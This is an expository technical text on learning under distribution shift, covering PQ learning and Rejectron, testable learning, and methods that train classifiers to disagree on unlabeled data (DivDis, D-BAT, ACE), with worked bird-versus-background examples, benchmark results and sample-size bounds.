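Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, named PQ learning after the training distribution *P* and the test distribution *Q*. The learner receives labeled examples from *P* and unlabeled inputs from *Q*. It outputs a classifier *h* and a set *S* of inputs on which to use it, and it rejects everything outside *S*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it must achieve

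(share of *P* rejected) + (share of *Q* accepted but mislabeled) ≤ *ε*.

The definition limits rejections on *P* because the learner should sometimes reject most of *Q*. The share of *Q* rejected can exceed the share of *P* rejected by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. Half of the bird pictures in deployment come from cells that were empty in training, so this distance is at least 0.5 and the learner may reject every picture from those cells.

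Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier *h* on the labeled examples.
2. Search the class for a rule *c* that agrees with *h* on every training example and disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
3. If *c* and *h* disagree on more than a share *ε* of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop and use *h* on whatever is left.

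Each round removes more than a share *ε* of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/*ε* rounds. The search in step 2 uses only ordinary training. With *n* training examples, the algorithm makes *n* + 1 copies of each one, labeled as *h* labels it, and adds one copy of each remaining test input with the opposite of *h*'s label. A rule with the fewest errors on this dataset is the *c* it needs, because a mistake on one training example adds more errors than the rule could avoid on all the test inputs combined. Neural methods such as Lee and colleagues' disagreeing heads, and a shift test called Detectron, rely on a similar idea.

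The algorithm works without identifying the correct rule. Suppose *h* were wrong on more than a share *ε* of the test inputs it still accepts. The correct rule belongs to the class, fits the training data and disagrees with *h* on exactly those inputs, so the search would have found it, or a rule that disagreed with *h* even more, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, since every *c* agrees with *h* on all of them, and this keeps rejections on *P* rare.

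On the bird data, the search finds "bird" if *h* follows the background and "background" if *h* follows the bird. In both cases, it rejects landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

A variant called URejectron doesn't use labels or *h*. It looks for any two rules that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many test inputs, so it automatically answers question (a), whether candidates diverge. It can reject more test inputs than necessary, because labels might already have ruled out one of the two rules. When Goldwasser and colleagues gave it lowercase handwritten letters as training inputs and a mixture of lowercase and capitals as test inputs, most of what it rejected was capitals.

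The unlabeled test inputs are essential here. Suppose the class is intervals on a line and every training example is negative. A positive interval could lie in any gap between the examples, so without test inputs the learner would have to reject every gap to guarantee few errors. With them, it can reject only the gaps that contain more than *k* test inputs and label everything else negative. Since the positive interval lies inside a single gap, the learner makes at most *k* errors.

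The guarantee comes at a price in data. For a class of VC dimension *v*, with *n* labeled examples and *n* test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that Rejectron rejects at most a share *ε*\* of *P* and mislabels at most 2*ε*\* of *Q*, where

*ε*\* = √(8*v* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/*δ*) / *n*.

With *v* = 10, a million examples of each kind and *δ* = 0.05, these limits are about 3.4% and 6.8%. Ordinary learning error shrinks roughly as *v*/*n*, much faster than √(*v*/*n*), but the researchers show that for some classes no PQ learner can beat the slower rate. For a neural network whose VC dimension exceeds the number of examples, *ε*\* is above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

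*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to sequences of actions, such as those of a self-driving car. The system follows one policy, a rule for choosing actions, until any of a small set of validators would act differently. The validators are other policies that fit the same demonstrations. With twenty validators drawn from a suitable distribution, a given rival policy diverges from the one being followed before any validator does on fewer than 5% of test sequences, on average. The proof starts with the case where the rival and the validators are 21 independent draws from the same distribution. By symmetry, the chance that the rival alone diverges first is then at most 1 in 21. Benoit and colleagues showed that a small set of varied rules may contain no good one, but such a set can still show where to stop, because none of the validators has to be the correct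 policy.

### Testable learning: accepting or rejecting the whole set

A hospital that wants to know whether it can use a classifier at all may prefer one verdict on its whole patient population. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a framework for this, called TDS learning for short. The learner gets labeled training examples and unlabeled test inputs, and either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

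- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's error on the test distribution is at most *ε*.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

A learner that always rejected would be sound, and one that always accepted would be complete, so only the combination is demanding.

The disagreement-based algorithm assumes that the class contains the correct rule and that the training distribution is known. It has four steps:

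1. Choose a training accuracy *ε*′ small enough that *ε*′ × *θ* ≤ *ε*/2, where *θ* is the disagreement coefficient of the class under the training distribution.
2. Train a classifier *f* on enough labeled examples to bring it within *ε*′ of the correct rule.
3. Find the region on which rules within *ε*′ of *f* disagree.
4. Reject if more than a share *ε*/2 of the test inputs fall in that region. Otherwise, accept and output *f*.

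For thresholds under a uniform training distribution, *θ* = 2. With *ε* = 0.1, an accuracy of *ε*′ = 0.02 is more than enough. If the trained threshold is 0.5, the region of disagreement runs from 0.48 to 0.52. The correct threshold is in that region, so the classifier can be wrong only there. When the test inputs are also uniform, about 4% of them fall in the region, which is under the 5% limit, so the learner accepts. If 30% of the test inputs fall in the region, it rejects.

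The coefficient comes from the training distribution, but the algorithm relies on it only for completeness, where the training and test distributions are the same. For soundness, the algorithm counts the actual test inputs in the region, so it doesn't need to apply the training coefficient to a different distribution.

Completeness is a weak guarantee because a learner can satisfy it and still reject harmless shifts. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) built learners for some geometric classes, and these learners must also accept a wide range of harmless shifts. They use the fact that only test inputs near the trained classifier's boundary can make a shift harmful.

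### Limits on what a test can certify

For some simple classes, the disagreement region is far too large. A *halfspace* is a linear rule with any cutoff. Suppose the training inputs have *d* features drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, so a typical input lies about √*d* from the center. The correct rule labels an input positive only if it lies more than √*d* from the center in one particular, unknown direction. Any two such rules disagree on at most 2e^(−*d*/2) of inputs. With 100 features, that is less than one in 10²¹, so training will practically never include a positive example. But any input farther than √*d* from the center is positive under the rule whose direction points straight at it, so the disagreement region contains nearly half of all inputs. Klivans and colleagues conclude that the disagreement method needs exponentially many samples for general halfspaces.

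They avoid this by adding a different test. When almost all training labels are the same, their algorithm checks that the averages of products of a few features in the test data are close to their Gaussian values. If they are, the test inputs don't stretch too far in any direction, so few of them can have the other label, whichever direction is correct. The algorithm then accepts and outputs the constant classifier that always gives the common label, without learning the direction. Its running time is *d*^O(log 1/*ε*), which is far below exponential in *d*.

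No TDS algorithm is efficient for some other classes, including monotone functions of *d* binary features and convex sets under a Gaussian distribution. In a monotone function, switching a feature on never turns a positive label negative. Klivans and colleagues prove that for both classes, when *d* is large enough, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04*d*) training examples or as many test inputs, even for an error of 10%. At *d* = 1,000, this is about a trillion. Ordinary learning of the same classes takes time exponential only in about √*d*, so certifying a classifier on new inputs can be much harder than training it.

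A further limit applies when no rule in the class is right everywhere. Let *λ* be the smallest sum of training and test error that any single rule achieves. Klivans and colleagues show that no learner can guarantee a test error below the order of *λ*. Their proof compares two situations in which the test inputs follow the training distribution. The test labels follow the training rule in the first and are all reversed in the second, where *λ* = 1. The learner sees identical data in both and, by completeness, must accept. A classifier that is almost always right in the first is almost always wrong in the second. Unlabeled inputs therefore cannot show that people have changed what they mean by a label. The original algorithms guaranteed an error of some constant times *λ*, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues brought this close to *λ*.

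### How the two frameworks relate

A PQ learner can be turned into a TDS learner by rejecting the whole test set whenever the PQ learner would reject too much of it. In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*: when nothing is assumed about the training distribution, any efficient TDS learner can be converted into an efficient PQ learner for the same class. This direction looks harder because a TDS learner gives a single verdict on the whole set, which does not show which inputs caused it.

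The conversion uses the TDS learner's rejections as well as its classifiers. If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier can label every input. If it rejects, it has distinguished a batch of test inputs from a batch of training inputs, which gives a weak way to tell whether a single input came from the test or training data. Repeating the procedure divides the inputs into three kinds of region. In some, the TDS learner accepts and supplies a classifier. Others contain almost only test inputs, and the PQ learner rejects those. The rest contain almost only training inputs, so the labels there hardly affect the test error.

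One consequence is that efficient TDS learning of halfspaces, with no assumption about the training distribution, is at least as hard as some problems that researchers believe to be intractable. This was already known for PQ learning. Klivans and colleagues also showed that a learner can PQ-learn halfspaces efficiently under any training distribution if it can make *membership queries*. Before seeing any test inputs, the learner chooses inputs from the support of the training distribution, meaning inputs that training could have produced, and requests their labels. These queries would not fill the empty cells in the bird data, because fully confounded training could never have produced a duck in a forest.

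With assumptions about the training distribution, PQ learning can be efficient without queries. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that repeatedly looks for sets of inputs much more common in testing than in training, and rejects them. It uses both the inputs and the trained classifier's outputs to find these sets. The paper considers rules that give a positive label when an input satisfies any one of *s* checklists of binary features. For these rules, the method reduces the running time from about *d*^√*s* to *d*^O(log² *s*) when the training inputs are uniformly distributed.

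### What acceptance means for the learned concept

Acceptance certifies that the remaining ambiguity does little harm on the inputs tested. It does not identify the concept. In the bird data, suppose the training pictures are fully confounded, the four candidates remain and *ε* = 0.1, so the disagreement-based test rejects when more than 5% of pictures fall in the two empty cells. Three possible deployments give different combinations of results:

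| Deployment pictures | Share in disagreement region | Verdict | What the network's outputs can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pairings only | 0% | Accept | Nothing about which candidate it learned |
| 2% landbirds on water, the rest usual pairings | 2% | Accept | Whether it is one of "bird" and "both" or one of "background" and "either" |
| 40% landbirds on water, 10% waterbirds on land | 50% | Reject | Which of the four it learned |

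In the first deployment, the test would accept a network that classifies by background alone, and an ornithologist could safely use that network on these pictures. The certificate would not cover a later stream that included ducks in forests.

The second deployment shows that an accepted set can still contain evidence about the concept. Errors on 2% of pictures are within the tolerance, but in a set of 1,000 that is about 20 landbirds on water, enough to show which concept the classifier learned if someone looks at its outputs on them.

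In the third deployment, the test would reject a network that always classifies by the bird, even if people wanted it to, because the test counts only the pictures on which the candidates disagree.

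## Experiments that train classifiers to disagree on unlabeled data

The version space of a neural network is too large to list. Lee and colleagues shrink it by treating two networks as the same if they give every deployment input the same label, but 1,000 pictures still allow up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labelings. Their method and two similar ones therefore sample the version space by training a few classifiers that all fit the labeled examples and pushing them to give different labels to unlabeled deployment inputs.

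Ordinary training does not produce a varied set of classifiers. On a toy task with three input coordinates, Lee and colleagues found that networks trained independently from different random starting points all relied on roughly the same mix of the three. On the fully confounded bird pictures, they trained two networks independently and used a few labels to pick the better one. That network's worst-group accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 82.4% for their method.

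A classifier's confidence is also a poor way to find the inputs where features that usually match differ. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives an example with two features that nearly always match in training. A model that has learned the misleading one is highly confident, and wrong, on inputs where the two differ.

### DivDis: heads with independent outputs

Lee and colleagues' method is called DivDis, short for "Diversify and Disambiguate". It uses one network with several heads, small final layers that each output their own label. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has three parts:

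loss = (errors of every head on the labeled examples) + *λ*₁ × (mutual information between heads) + *λ*₂ × (a penalty for lopsided outputs)

The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are settings. If *A* and *B* are the labels that two heads give to an unlabeled input, their mutual information is

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ],

summed over all pairs of labels. It is zero when one head's label is no help in predicting the other's.

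Lee and colleagues point out that a head trained to disagree with another head everywhere could reverse that head's labels and still rely on exactly the same features. Penalizing mutual information between the heads' predictions rules this out, because with two labels an exact reversal has as much mutual information as an exact copy.

The bird data happen to suit this loss well. In deployment, 20% of pictures show a waterbird, 50% show water, and 10% show both. Since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, "bird" and "background" are independent, and their mutual information is zero. The mutual information of "bird" and "both" is about 0.19 (using natural logarithms), so the loss favors the first pair.

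The third part keeps a head from giving nearly all unlabeled inputs the same label. It compares the share of inputs the head assigns to each label with an expected share, which can be taken from the training set. Removing this part lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird pictures from 82.4% to 77.5%.

On a toy task with points in a square, two DivDis heads first learned similar rules and then diverged, one classifying by the horizontal coordinate and the other by the vertical. With twenty linear heads, the boundaries spread across the whole range that the labels allowed. DivDis can therefore sample the version space quite thoroughly when the hypothesis class is this small.

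### D-BAT: disagreement on every input

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate networks one after another. The first learns from the labeled examples in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same examples, but it also pays a penalty on each unlabeled input:

−log [ *p*₁(0) *p*₂(1) + *p*₁(1) *p*₂(0) ]

Here *p*₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and the other terms are defined in the same way. The bracket is the probability that the two networks would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. The penalty is zero only if this probability is 1.

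This method resembles the search inside Rejectron and has a similar justification. If the correct rule fits the training labels, the first network's error on the deployment data can't exceed its disagreement there with the rule that differs from it most while still fitting those labels. Training the second network is an attempt to find that rule.

The concept the second network learns depends heavily on which one the first learned. If the first follows the background, the second has to reverse the first's labels for landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so it learns "bird". Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this for two binary features. If the first network instead learns "both", it calls all of these mismatched pictures "landbird". The second must then call them all "waterbird", so it learns "either", and neither network learns "bird" or "background".

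Daniels and colleagues report that D-BAT does poorly on datasets where neither concept is much easier to learn than the other. They attribute this to the first network's boundary, which on such datasets tends to cut through the groups of inputs on which the concepts disagree.

### ACE: disagreement on selected inputs

ACE, the method Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, leaves most unlabeled inputs alone. It takes as a setting a lower bound on the mix rate, written *r̄*. With two heads, two labels and a batch of *N* unlabeled inputs, each training step works like this:

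1. For every input, compute the probability that head 1 outputs 0 and head 2 outputs 1, which is *p*₁(0) × *p*₂(1). Do the same for the opposite combination.
2. For each combination, select the *k* inputs with the highest probability, where *k* is *N* × *r̄*/2, rounded down.
3. Treat the combination as the correct pair of labels for those inputs, and train both heads on it.

If *T*₀₁ and *T*₁₀ are the two selected sets, the loss on the unlabeled data is

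(1/*k*) Σ over *T*₀₁ of [ −log *p*₁(0) − log *p*₂(1) ] + (1/*k*) Σ over *T*₁₀ of [ −log *p*₁(1) − log *p*₂(0) ].

The total loss adds both heads' errors on the labeled examples.

Take a batch of four pictures with *r̄* = 0.5, so that *k* = 1. Label 1 is "waterbird", and the heads have only just begun to differ:

| Picture | *p*₁(waterbird) | *p*₂(waterbird) | Head 1 "landbird", head 2 "waterbird" | Head 1 "waterbird", head 2 "landbird" |
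|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallard on a lake | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Sparrow in bamboo | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Sparrow on a lake | 0.40 | 0.60 | **0.36** | 0.16 |
| Mallard in bamboo | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.18 | **0.33** |

ACE selects the sparrow on the lake for the first combination and the mallard in bamboo for the second. The sparrow adds −ln 0.60 − ln 0.60 = 1.02 to the loss, and the mallard adds −ln 0.60 − ln 0.55 = 1.11, for a total of 2.13. Training lowers this loss by raising the probabilities that head 1 assigns to landbird for the sparrow and waterbird for the mallard, and that head 2 assigns to the opposite labels. Once all four reach 0.9, the loss is 0.42. Head 1 now classifies by the bird and head 2 by the background, even though training used no background labels.

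On the same batch, D-BAT's penalty is about 0.65 for the sparrow on the lake and 0.67 for the mallard in bamboo, but 1.97 for each of the two ordinary pictures, because the heads agree on them. D-BAT therefore pushes the heads to disagree most strongly where "bird" and "background" give the same label. DivDis uses only totals over the batch, and its mutual information here is 0.06. If the heads computed "bird" and "background" with certainty, D-BAT's penalty would be infinite, while DivDis's mutual information and the ACE loss would both fall to zero, so each loss suits a different mix of unlabeled data.

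The method from Daniels and colleagues reselects inputs in every batch and raises *r̄* gradually from zero. When one combination is much more common than the other, as in the bird data, a variant pools the two combinations and selects the inputs with the highest probabilities overall. Both heads can train at the same time, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues found that joint training was unstable with their loss.

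### What the methods recover on confounded data

The simplest benchmarks join two small images, either of which is enough to predict the label in training. In one, every handwritten 0 in the training set is paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, while the unlabeled images pair digits and vehicles in any combination. Pagliardini and colleagues measured accuracy with the vehicle as the correct label. A standard network scored 50.0%, which is chance, because it had learned the digit. D-BAT scored 73.3%, and DivDis scored just over 75% in Lee and colleagues' version of the benchmark. When coats and dresses replaced the vehicles, D-BAT scored 94.8%.

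The unlabeled images don't have to show the objects being classified. When Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabeled images with frogs, cats and other categories, D-BAT's accuracy on the vehicles was still 58.0%. The equivalent change for clothing lowered accuracy only to 89.0%.

Lee and colleagues also removed the exceptions from three realistic datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities annotated with attributes such as "smiling". In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and contradictions tend to contain words such as "never" or "nobody". Worst-group accuracies were as follows:

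| Intended concept | Confounded with | Standard network | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Attractive | Smiling | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair | High cheekbones | 71.9% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup | Big lips | 23.0% | 73.5% |
| Contradiction | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |

Methods built for partial confounding don't help much here. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-off group, scored 47.1% on the bird pictures because the groups it is meant to protect are empty. Training a network's heads to disagree made the result slightly worse in the hair example, though, where a standard network probably already favored hair over cheekbones.

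These figures are for the better head or network. DivDis chose its head using 16 labeled deployment inputs, and D-BAT chose its network by accuracy on validation data. A high score therefore shows that one of the heads or networks learned the intended concept, but the unlabeled data did not identify which one.

The other head matters just as much for determining which concept a classifier learned. Daniels and colleagues measured both heads, using test labels to match them to concepts. On confounded versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis recovered the intended concept more accurately than the misleading one, even though both concepts fit the training data and standard networks preferred the misleading one. Averaged over six confounded datasets, ACE with *r̄* = 0.5 ("ACE 0.5") had the highest combined accuracy on the two concepts when the mix rate was at least 0.5.

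A set of heads can also miss a concept almost entirely. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on collages of four images in which each image predicted the label during training. With four heads, the best accuracy by any head was 99.4% for the handwritten digit, 75.1% for the house number, 66.1% for the clothing and 53.4% for the small photograph. Guessing would give 50%, and a reference classifier got 68.7% on the photographs, so the heads had barely learned that concept.

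### When some training pictures break the correlation

Daniels and colleagues also tested two setups on the ordinary Waterbirds set, including its 5% of exceptions. In the first, both heads had to match the bird labels in training. In the second, one head had to match the bird labels and the other had to match background labels, which the researchers supplied.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst group | Bird (both label sets) | Background (both label sets) | Bird, worst group (both label sets) |
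|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 50.3% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 66.9% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% | 87.9% | 89.7% | 54.3% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 75.6% |

If each bird type is split evenly between the backgrounds, a head that classifies the birds perfectly matches the background labels on only half of the pictures. So a head that scores 72.9% on background follows it only loosely, while one that scores 90.7% follows it fairly closely. The 90.7% is the more impressive of ACE 0.5's two figures, because the exceptions in the training data penalize any head that follows the background.

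On bird accuracy alone, DivDis and ACE 0.5 are close, and their worst-group accuracies vary enough between runs to overlap. D-BAT gained most from the second set of labels. Daniels and colleagues suggest that these labels helped D-BAT's first network learn a cleaner background concept, which gave the second network a better rule to disagree with. This fits the four-cell example above, where a muddled first network leads to a muddled second one.

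### How much depends on the learner

Proposition 2 in Benoit and colleagues leaves it to the learning algorithm to steer a diverse set towards useful concepts. Their experiments show how unreliable the steering can be. They ran DivDis and D-BAT on the fully confounded bird pictures, starting from different networks. Most had been through pretraining, an earlier round of training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These are some of the worst-group accuracies:

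| Starting network | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pretrained with labels | 70.5% | 67.7% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained without labels (MoCo-v2) | 49.4% | 36.1% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained with labels | 22.7% | 57.2% |
| Vision transformer, pretrained without labels (MAE) | 38.9% | 55.5% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining | 25.0% | 15.0% |

The gap between the best and second-best pretrained model is 21 points for DivDis and 10 for D-BAT. The best model also differs between datasets. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, the vision transformer pretrained with labels was best for both methods, by about 15 and 17 points, though it gave DivDis only 22.7% on the birds. Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which model would do best.

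Smaller experimental choices also affect the results. With the same kind of network, DivDis scored 82.4% in Lee and colleagues' experiments but 70.5% in Benoit and colleagues'. The difference may be because Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's random alterations of the training images and used a different version of the dataset.

Pretraining seems to change which concept the heads find but to have little effect on whether that concept is learnable. In a separate test on Waterbirds, DivDis without pretraining had a worst-group accuracy of 28.9%, yet two fresh networks trained on its labels agreed on 91% of further pictures. With pretraining, worst-group accuracy was 81.3% and agreement was 86%.

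Training more heads did not make up for a poor starting network. Benoit and colleagues tried up to five heads with the second-best networks and found no meaningful gain. On the bird pictures, DivDis scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five, and it got worse with 64. They suspect that averaging the penalty over so many pairs makes it hard to minimize. Lee and colleagues did gain from using four heads on the collages, where the house-number accuracy had been only 66.5% with two, but the collages have four features by construction, so there were more features for the extra heads to learn.

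The clearest demonstration is an experiment in which Benoit and colleagues changed nothing but the unlabeled data and reversed which architecture succeeded. They compared a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple type of network, with an 18-layer residual network. The intended labeling again split the small photographs into two groups of five categories. The researchers then took two other labelings, one that MLPs learn especially easily and one that residual networks do. They trained D-BAT only on images for which all three labelings agreed, and built two unlabeled sets:

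| Unlabeled data | MLP | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Intended labels always oppose the MLP's favorite and match the residual network's favorite half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Intended labels always oppose the residual network's favorite and match the MLP's favorite half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's training procedure explains the reversal. The first network learns the labeling it is biased toward, and the second is trained to give the opposite labels on the unlabeled images. The second network's labels are correct if the intended labels are the exact opposite of the first network's, but no better than guessing if the intended labels match the first network's half the time. Replacing the MLP with a vision transformer gave the same pattern, with 76.4% against 58.1% on one unlabeled set and 68.1% against 79.0% on the other.

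The researchers chose these labelings to produce the effect and tested only D-BAT, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a reversal would happen by chance. But it shows that the same labeled examples and unlabeled images can yield different sets of concepts for different learners. If one learner's set lacks the background, for example, that is weak evidence that a deployed network of another type doesn't use it.

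### Disagreement over irrelevant features

Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement alone is not always enough to find the intended concept. Heads can fit the labeled examples and still disagree because of unrelated features. For example, if the deployment pictures come from a new camera with a slight blue tint, one head could follow the background everywhere, while the other follows the background in untinted pictures and predicts the opposite label in tinted ones. Both would fit the training data, and D-BAT's penalty on the new pictures would be zero, but neither head would use the bird to make its predictions.

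Pagliardini and colleagues describe the same weakness in their method, which fails to find diverse features when distinguishing training inputs from unlabeled ones is easier than learning a second feature. A poor choice of unlabeled data can therefore introduce a new shortcut. For future work, Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences between the network's internal representations of the two kinds of input, which would make a tint harder to exploit.

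For some purposes, disagreement over an irrelevant feature is harmless or even useful. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to label clean satellite and aerial images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. The method blurs each training image with probability 0.3. Its aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs, so each head need not correspond to a concept that a person would recognize.

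Other recent work uses the unlabeled data to train a single classifier. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses very few unlabeled inputs and trains for the worst of a range of plausible deployment distributions. It reports accuracy gains over standard training of 38.9% on Waterbirds and 49.5% on CelebA. A single improved classifier may be all a user needs, but it doesn't provide a list of alternatives to compare with an existing one.

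### Comparing a deployed classifier with the set

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE produce new classifiers. To find out which concept an existing classifier follows, an observer has to run it and the new classifiers on the same deployment inputs and compare their labels. The comparison requires no correct labels, but somebody has to look at the pictures on which the new classifiers disagree and work out what each one responds to.

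If one head follows the bird and the other the background, the observer can sort the pictures on which the heads disagree by which one outputs "waterbird". This separates landbirds on water from waterbirds on land. The deployed network's outputs for the two groups then show whether it follows "bird", "background", "both" or "either", so two heads are enough to recognize all four candidates. Daniels and colleagues have a similar hope for their method, that a set of distinct concepts can serve as a basis for more complicated ones. If the deployed network often departs from both heads on pictures where they agree, it is following something outside that set.

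Errors by the heads make the comparison less reliable. ACE 0.5's heads have accuracies of 92.8% for the bird and 90.7% for the background. If they make their errors independently and equally often in every kind of picture, and half of the pictures are diverging inputs, the heads disagree on half of all pictures, but about 15% of those disagreements are on ordinary pictures that one head got wrong. A deployed network that followed the background perfectly would then match the background head in only 91% of the disagreements. The observer might take the other 9% as a sign that the network sometimes uses the bird. Inspecting those pictures would help to show whether the network or the head was wrong.

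Benoit and colleagues' results suggest training the heads with the same architecture and pretraining as the deployed network, so that one of them is more likely to learn the same concept. With D-BAT, the observer can use the deployed network itself as the first network. The second network then learns a different concept that fits the same training labels. On inputs where the two networks disagree, the labels did not determine what the deployed network would do. If most of these inputs are pictures of sparrows on lakes and mallards in forests, one network probably classifies by bird and the other by background. The deployed network's outputs on those pictures then show whether it uses the bird or the background.

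## How much diverging data is needed

One diverging input can be enough to tell two known candidates apart. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, which have to discover the candidates, need many more. Their results also depend on the proportion of diverging inputs in the unlabeled data.

### Two known candidates

Suppose an observer wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one diverging input. All *n* independent pictures fail to diverge with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the quantity behind the error bound (1 − *r*)ⁿ/2, so the requirement is

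(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) ≤ ln 0.05. Because ln(1 − *r*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *r*).

When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the observer needs roughly 3/*r* pictures.

| Mix rate | Pictures for a 95% chance | Pictures for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
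| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of pictures needed depends more on the mix rate than on the confidence level. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more pictures, while a mix rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

With all four candidates in the bird data, the number of pictures needed depends on the rarest combination. This is waterbirds on land, which make up 10% of deployment pictures, so the observer again needs 29. The chance that none of those 29 shows a landbird on water is less than one in a million.

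A classifier that follows each concept only some of the time requires more diverging inputs, about 100 to estimate how often it follows each one. Collecting them takes about 100/*r* pictures, where *r* is the mix rate. This comes to 200 pictures at a mix rate of 0.5 and 100,000 at 0.001.

### Candidates not known in advance

Suppose the observer knows only that the classifier follows some rule in a class *H*. The observer can record the classifier's outputs on *n* pictures and pick any rule in *H* that reproduces them all. The chosen rule could still disagree with the classifier on a share *ε* or more of deployment inputs if none of the *n* pictures is among those inputs. To rule this out, the sample must include at least one picture from every set of inputs on which a rule in *H* disagrees with the classifier this much, and there may be infinitely many such sets.

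How many pictures this takes depends on how flexible the class is, as measured by its VC dimension *d*. This is 1 for thresholds, 2 for intervals and 3 for straight lines in a plane. A standard argument then bounds the chance of missing a set:

1. Imagine drawing *n* more pictures after the first *n*. If the first *n* miss a set of probability at least *ε*, the second *n* will include at least *εn*/2 pictures from that set at least half of the time, provided that *n* is at least 8/*ε*.
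2. Shuffle all 2*n* pictures and deal them into two halves. The chance that *εn*/2 or more pictures from one set all land in the second half is at most 2^(−*εn*/2).
3. Rules from a class of VC dimension *d* can label 2*n* pictures in at most (2e*n*/*d*)^*d* ways, where e is about 2.718. On these pictures there are therefore at most that many different disagreement sets to worry about.

Putting the steps together,

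P(the sample misses some set) ≤ 2 × (2e*n*/*d*)^*d* × 2^(−*εn*/2).

For *d* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, this falls below 5% at about 2,150 pictures, compared with 29 for two known candidates that diverge equally often. The number rises to about 29,000 for *ε* = 0.01 and 363,000 for *ε* = 0.001. These numbers are enough for any class with a VC dimension of 10, though some classes need fewer.

The argument applies to a classifier fixed before the pictures arrive. For the same sample to work for any classifier someone might train later, it has to distinguish every pair of rules in the class. The exponent *d* then becomes 2*d*, and the required sample size at *ε* = 0.1 rises to about 4,600.

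For a network with a VC dimension of one million, the bound is about 200 million pictures at *ε* = 0.1. An observer of a large network therefore has to rely on a shorter list of candidates, or on the network's tendency to learn some rules rather than others.

### Why training takes more than one diverging input

A network flexible enough to memorize a single picture of a duck in a forest can change its label for that picture without changing any others. Two heads could then disagree about the duck even if neither had learned the concept "bird". With many pictures of ducks in forests and sparrows on lakes, a rule about birds becomes easier to learn than a long list of exceptions.

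Training also processes data in small batches, which contained 64 unlabeled inputs in most of Daniels and colleagues' experiments. At a mix rate of 0.01, only 47% of such batches contain any diverging input, and at 0.001 only 6% do. In the rest, any pressure to disagree acts on ordinary pictures. Collecting ten times as many pictures from the same source would not change these percentages, so the proportion of diverging inputs matters as well as the count.

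Pagliardini and colleagues deal with this partly by reducing the weight of D-BAT's disagreement penalty. Their best weights ranged from 1 to 0.000001, with 0.0001 for the bird pictures. They give two reasons for the range. Larger networks can more easily find a way to disagree without using a different feature. And when the unlabeled data resemble the training data, a strong penalty may force the second network to contradict the first network's correct predictions.

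Similar evidence comes from a related problem, in which a learner must use data from several environments to find the features that remain reliable across them. In synthetic tests, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found that increasing a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 improved feature selection more than any other change. Increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 also helped, but with diminishing returns once diversity was high.

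### The mix rate that suits each loss

A pair of heads that computes the two true concepts perfectly should get the lowest possible loss on the unlabeled data. If it doesn't, training can lower the loss by moving the heads away from the concepts. Daniels and colleagues call a loss that meets this condition a *proper scoring rule*, and they work out when each of the three losses meets it for two concepts with two labels.

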